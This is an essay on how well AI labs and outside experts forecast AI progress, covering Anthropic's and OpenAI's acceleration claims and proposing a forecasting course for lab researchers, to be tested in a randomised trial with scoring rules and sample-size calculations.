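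In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Because Anthropic decides when its own threshold is met, these statements are little evidence of its forecasting skill. Its expectation about future models is a forecast, but Anthropic did not include a number or date in the filing that would let anyone score it.

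Anthropic's private estimate was more accurate than those of well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. These estimates may not all measure exactly the same thing, but people with access to Anthropic's internal results seem to have had a clear advantage.

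### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out step by step what a doubling of progress requires, which makes staff reports of very large productivity gains look less implausible.

In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in effective compute. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve by a factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three years' worth.

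Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simplest model Cotra considers, research output depends equally on labour and experiments:

output = √(labour × experiments)

With no extra experiments, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess is that researchers would now need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12x.

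This striking agreement does not validate the staff reports, because Cotra's answer could easily be half or twice as large under other assumptions. The employees were also describing their own work with internal models, which may not represent the whole company. But the calculation does show that a lab can't discount all self-reports just because the developers in METR's trial misjudged the direction of AI's effect on their speed. Those developers used early-2025 tools, and a correction learned from one generation of AI may be wrong for the next.

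### OpenAI's goals and results

OpenAI has made a few predictions that outsiders can check. In November 2025, it predicted in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026, and said it was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. But its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026. OpenAI's staff underestimated AI progress even though they had seen its unreleased models and had a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

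OpenAI also set a goal in autumn 2025 of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A goal is not necessarily a forecast, because a company can set a goal that it thinks it will probably miss. This goal was also vague about how often the intern had to succeed and how much help it could have. OpenAI reported in September that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes had needed at least one human intervention. In its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour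 tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Someone who expected an intern to work alone most of the time could reasonably say that OpenAI had missed its goal.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast of these completion rates, but they would make a good forecasting question. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. If log-odds kept rising at that pace, by March 2028 agents would complete about 92% of such tasks unaided. The question would need careful wording, because researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and OpenAI uses an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded.

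### Forecasting an acceleration in advance

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI was to accelerate AI research threefold. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

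The two groups also estimated how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, reaching 20.5%. This suggests that the experts either already expected such a result or considered it nearly irrelevant. The superforecasters evidently did neither, so results from month-long projects could bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

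The superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. METR describes the study as only suggestive, because it was small and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently.

METR's findings at Anthropic make the threefold acceleration look more likely than the superforecasters thought, but they don't show that it will happen. If Anthropic made two years of normal progress in the year to October 2026, it would need to make four more years' worth in the next year to reach six in two years. It may need less than that, because the pilot's baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's was a more recent period when progress was probably faster.

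### Private results and commercial pressure

Public forecasting contests rarely measure how well people inside AI companies can predict. The participant who saw GPT-4's MMLU result early declined to forecast MMLU scores, with good reason, and employees generally must keep such results secret. The best-informed people therefore stay out of the contests or leave their best information unused, and they build no public record. Private results matter a great deal. Mowshowitz argues that anyone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see steady progress with a single jump in 2026, but that including the unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer.

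People inside the companies also face pressures that contest participants don't. Fast progress attracts investors and staff, while admitting to a dangerous capability can slow a release, bring in outside reviewers or invite regulation. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgment on its risk reports, which also go to the board and a separate trust. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendations.

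These pressures don't always push forecasts in the same direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026, OpenAI publicised how much AI was speeding up its research while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. Outsiders therefore can't correct company forecasts by assuming they are all too optimistic.

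Comparing what people believed privately with what they published can separate poor judgment from poor incentives. The developers in METR's trial had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so their error came from poor judgment, and better feedback could have reduced it. Anthropic's private estimate in August was close to METR's later one, but the public version left out the uncertainty. Training the staff who made the estimate would not have prevented this omission, because they had already written that the factor might exceed two.

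OpenAI's prediction about discoveries is harder to classify because the company may have misjudged its own models, or it may have been cautious in public while expecting more. Only private forecasts with dates and probabilities could show which. Anthropic already has some numerical forecasts of future models. It could score them after each release and publish the average error without revealing the underlying results.

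## How could a lab train its forecasters and test the result?

A lab could give its researchers about four hours of instruction and practice, then have them write down forecasts and score those forecasts as soon as results arrive. Testing whether the training works would be harder. A trial would need between 90 and 400 people to detect a benefit like the one in the geopolitical tournament. It would also need dozens of questions whose answers don't all depend on the same breakthrough, and finding those questions may be harder than recruiting the people.

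### A training programme

| Part | Main supporting finding | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of instruction | About 30 minutes of instruction made people more accurate than reading articles did (d = 0.56) | Moderate for world events, untested for AI capabilities |
| Three hours of calibration practice | Intelligence analysts' ranges improved a lot, but they became more underconfident on true/false questions | Fairly good for ranges, weak for probabilities |
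| Written forecasts before each training run or evaluation | One research group's forecasts for two benchmarks were close to the results | Weak |
| Prompt scoring | Weather forecasters get quick feedback and are well calibrated, but trials of feedback disagree | Mixed |
| Pooled estimates | The median beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament | Strong, except for errors that everyone shares |

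The hour of instruction should teach a procedure, because describing common biases to people has usually done little to remove them. For AI, the procedure could be a form that researchers later fill in for every real forecast. They would first enter the current record, the date someone last checked it, the highest possible score, and what at least two reference classes imply. They would then enter a probability or a range.

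A lab can use real machine-learning experiments instead of trivia for calibration practice. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues released 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program, along with the measured effects, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). In one case, adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions cut the program's error from 0.432 to 0.361. A researcher could read the task, the current score and the proposed change, give a probability that the change helps and a 90% interval for the new score, then check the measured result. The team asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so the share that helped is not a useful base rate for a lab's own ideas.

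The dataset also includes forecasts by AI models. The best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, predicted correctly 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When the score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average.

Telling researchers to predict bigger changes because their forecasts fall short of the most extreme results would probably make those forecasts worse. Extreme results are partly unforeseeable, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will predict smaller changes than the most extreme ones that occur. The useful check is whether changes turn out, on average, as large as the forecaster predicted. The published figures imply that for each standard deviation of change Opus 5.5 predicted, the score actually changed by about 0.8 standard deviations (its R² of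 0.49 divided by its slope of 0.61), so its predictions were slightly too large.

Both Mule and colleagues and Wen and colleagues collected pairs of research ideas from published papers. A lab could use these pairs as thousands more practice questions, but it should check the answers first. Wen and colleagues used an AI model to extract results from papers, and people found errors in 11% of the examples in the first round of checks. The error rate was 2.5% after four rounds.

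A few hours of calibration practice may be enough. *Course Overview*, the introduction to a forecasting course at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that after this initial training, forecasts go badly wrong mainly because people miss an important consideration, such as the backlog of tests that seems to have distorted San Francisco's count of Covid cases in January 2022. This is a teacher's view, not an experimental result, but it fits the AI forecasts that went wrong because people didn't know the current record. The lab's form should therefore have space to list considerations.

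Researchers should fill in the form alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a collaboration that included Anthropic staff, used a similar process. Experienced researchers scored AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The resulting benchmark measures whether AI models agree with the researchers' preferences, not whether the proposals worked. If a lab recorded how such proposals turned out, it could also learn whose judgment is reliable.

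Scoring forecasts promptly takes little effort, but studies in medicine show that it doesn't always help. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, feedback improved interns' calibration when diagnosing chest X-rays, but apparently only on easier cases. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, showing residents the correct diagnosis did not improve their calibration on harder cases and made them more underconfident about diagnoses they had got right. *How good are clinicians in predicting the presence of Pseudomonas spp* found that clinicians did not get better at predicting which bacteria were in foot infections over two years, despite two presentations of interim results.

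Feedback may help more if forecasters also work out why they were wrong. In a worksheet from the Berkeley course, *Inner Game of Forecasting* (2025), students review their forecast of how full the campus weight room would be one morning (the answer was 76%). They discuss in small groups whether they split the question up badly, missed a consideration, relied too much on one base rate, or made their range too wide or too narrow. A lab could spend 20 minutes on the same exercise after each major evaluation.

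### Who already does something similar?

The Berkeley course is the closest existing programme. It began in 2022 and was still running in February 2025. It includes calibration practice, several forecasts a week, discussion with other students, and a public leaderboard on which the instructors also compete. Domke's *Making Predictions*, a course for computer science students at the University of Massachusetts, covers cognitive biases, skilled forecasters, ways to combine judgments, and prediction markets. Neither course appears to have published a comparison with untrained students.

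Lab staff can also take part in the AI Digest survey, which would show how their forecasts compare with outsiders', but only once a year. The survey has a 2026 edition, according to Epoch AI. No AI company appears to have published a programme that combines training, scored forecasts and a control group.

### Designing a fair test

The lab should randomly decide who takes the course. Everyone should then answer the same questions by the same deadline, as in the joint experiment that Mellers has proposed, to avoid the objections that *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* raised about the tournament.

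The control group should spend the same amount of time on something that seems worthwhile, such as reading articles about AI forecasting that don't explain how to forecast more accurately. A briefing on the latest models would be a poor choice because the new knowledge might improve forecasts as much as the course does. With enough people, the lab could give the briefing to a third group and find out whether it or the course helps more. The lab could offer the course to everyone else after the trial.

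Trained researchers may pass on what they learned to colleagues in the untrained group. The lab can avoid this by assigning whole teams to one group or the other, but then it needs more people, because teammates tend to forecast alike. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, it needs 1.7 times as many people (1 + 7 × 0.1).

AI use could also hide the effect of training, because participants who copy the same system will give similar answers whether or not they took the course. The lab should give everyone the same assistant or none, and also score the assistant's forecasts. If the assistant forecasts more accurately than both groups, the lab may not need the course.

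The organisers should publish the main measure of success before the trial. The person who decides how each question resolved should not know who gave which forecast. A second test three months later would show whether the benefit lasts. The study of medical interns could not show this because it tested them immediately after the feedback.

### Scoring ranges

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, the lab can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the same idea to a full range of outcomes. A forecast of a benchmark score implies a probability that the result will be at most 70%, at most 71%, and so on for every possible threshold. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast with its own squared error, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors across all thresholds:

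CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x. O(x) is 1 if the result was at most x and 0 if it was higher. Lower scores are better, and they are in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If a person gives a single number instead of a range, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

| Forecast of a benchmark score | CRPS if the result is 80% | CRPS if the result is 95% |
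|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 70% to 90% | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Spread evenly from 60% to 100% | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Spread evenly from 60% to 70% | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| Exactly 75% | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The forecast from 70% to 90% scores best if the result is 80%, but the wider one does better if the result is far from 80%. The CRPS is a proper score, so researchers can't expect to gain by reporting a wider or narrower range than the one they believe.

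Researchers can give their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and software can fill in the rest of the curve. The lab should put the scores for all questions on a common scale before averaging them, for example by dividing each score by the usual spread of results on that task. Otherwise a question measured in millions of dollars would affect the average far more than one measured in percentage points.

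### How many people?

Researchers usually design a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individuals' scores. The tournament rows below use standardised scores.

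| Effect to detect | Difference ÷ standard deviation | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, season 1 (probability training) | 0.12 ÷ 0.263 | 0.46 | About 75 |
| Tournament, season 2 | 0.15 ÷ 0.250 | 0.60 | About 45 |
| Tournament, season 3 | 0.08 ÷ 0.275 | 0.29 | About 185 |
| Tournament, season 4 | 0.07 ÷ 0.251 | 0.28 | About 205 |
| Feedback for cancer specialists | 0.01 ÷ 0.078 | 0.13 | About 950 |

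The figure for the cancer study is very rough. The standard deviation in the table was estimated from the confidence intervals that Doussau and colleagues report, assuming 74 people per group. Their p-value of 0.51 implies a smaller d of about 0.11, which would require about 1,340 people per group. But they rounded the Brier scores, so the unrounded difference could have been nearly 0.02, which would require only about 240 per group.

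The tournament figures are probably too optimistic for a lab. They come from volunteers who answered more than 30 questions each and chose which ones to answer. With fewer questions, luck affects each person's average more, so the same benefit is harder to detect.

Testing people before the course would reduce the number needed. If their scores on that test correlate at 0.6 with their later scores, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts the required number by 0.6², or 36%. The first-season figure would fall from 75 to 48 people per group, and the third-season figure from 185 to about 118.

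Few labs could spare even 150 researchers, but several labs could run the trial together or recruit academics. The trial would mainly require participants' time. If each of 150 people spent four hours on the course or the control activity, then answered 50 questions at nine minutes each, as Wen and colleagues' experts did, that would take 11.5 hours per person. The total would be about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year.

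### Why questions are scarcer than people

A trial with too few questions can miss a real benefit, however many people take part. Training may help on some questions and hurt on others. For example, a lesson on base rates helps when progress continues as before but hurts when there is a breakthrough. Suppose training improves the Brier score by 0.02 on average (on the 0 to 1 scale), but the benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.06. With 50 unrelated questions, the choice of questions alone gives the average benefit a standard error of 0.06 / √50, or about 0.0085. Even with unlimited participants, the trial would have only about a 65% chance of detecting the benefit. It would need 71 unrelated questions to reach 80%.

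Questions about AI benchmarks are not unrelated, because one better language model can raise scores on many of them at once. If the benefits of training on any two questions have a correlation of r, then k questions are worth only this many unrelated ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.2, fifty questions carry as much information as 4.6 unrelated ones, and the chance of detecting the benefit falls to about 11%. Even 500 questions would carry slightly less information than five unrelated ones. The 0.06 and 0.2 are illustrations, since nobody appears to have measured these values for AI forecasts.

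A trial that ignored this problem could easily reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a course that only told people to expect faster progress would seem very effective in a year with a breakthrough, because it would improve their forecasts on dozens of questions at once, but it might seem harmful the year after.

Labs have a partial solution, because they constantly run small experiments that give results within days. Researchers could forecast the results of planned training experiments, internal evaluations, or ablations, which rerun an experiment without one component to see how much it mattered. If a trial used 100 such questions, five from each of 20 unrelated projects, with a correlation of 0.2 within each project, the same formula shows that they would provide about as much information as 56 unrelated questions.

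The organisers would have to choose experiments whose results are neither obvious nor impossible to predict, which a pilot could help identify. If nobody can predict the results, as seemed true of Wen and colleagues' experts, no course will make a visible difference. Bansal and colleagues found that predictability varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance on a task about detecting toxic comments but only 39% on one about identifying dog breeds. The lab should also repeat experiments with small effects, because random variation can determine whether a change seems to help.

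A forecasting question should also state the exact settings. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models carry out the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same in 58 cases. The exceptions included vague ideas that left important choices to the model.

People could get better at forecasting ablations without getting better at forecasting capabilities a year ahead, so a trial should include some questions about major models as a secondary measure. Researchers should combine the results from several labs and years before drawing conclusions from them.

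### Hazards of scoring staff

Lab researchers can influence the events they forecast. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of reaching a target if it works hard and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A member who works hard and says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. If she says 5% and neglects the project, her expected score is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, which is much better because lower scores are better. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation and proposes a class of rules that don't. A simpler precaution is to collect researchers' forecasts of their own projects but not base any reward on them.

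Researchers may also care what the lab does with a forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee, where estimates of whether candidates would accept an offer affect who gets one. In a lab, someone who wants computing power for a project has a reason to exaggerate the project's chances of success.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines one remedy, which is to ask for a separate forecast for each option the lab might choose. But the lab can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. A researcher who dislikes a project can give it a very low chance of success, and if the lab believes her and cancels it, the lab won't find out whether she was right.

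Leaderboards cause other problems. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a person trying to keep a good average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions. Someone whose average is 0.09 (on the 0 to 1 scale) should answer only when she thinks the probability is below 10% or above 90%, but a lab often needs advice least on those questions. Prizes for the top few places also give people reasons to hide information and state more extreme probabilities than they believe. A lab could avoid both problems by making every question compulsory and rewarding the whole group for the accuracy of its pooled forecast.

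A file of internal forecasts would also be valuable to anyone betting on AI. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential search data to make more than $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI dismissed an employee for allegedly using internal knowledge in a similar way, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. A lab should ban staff from betting on its results and limit who can see the forecasts. If the lab uses an outside AI assistant, it also has to consider what confidential information people will type into the assistant.

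Researchers may also become good at forecasting benchmark results without learning to predict how a model will perform in practice. Benchmark questions can be settled quickly and clearly, so they will tend to dominate any list. In the laboratory and programming trials described earlier, AI helped people much less than forecasters expected. A lab could therefore include questions about practical use, such as how often people will have to step in when an agent does a day-long task, or how much time a new model will save in a timed comparison. It should score these separately, because good results on a hundred benchmark questions could otherwise hide poor results on the ten that matter most for safety.
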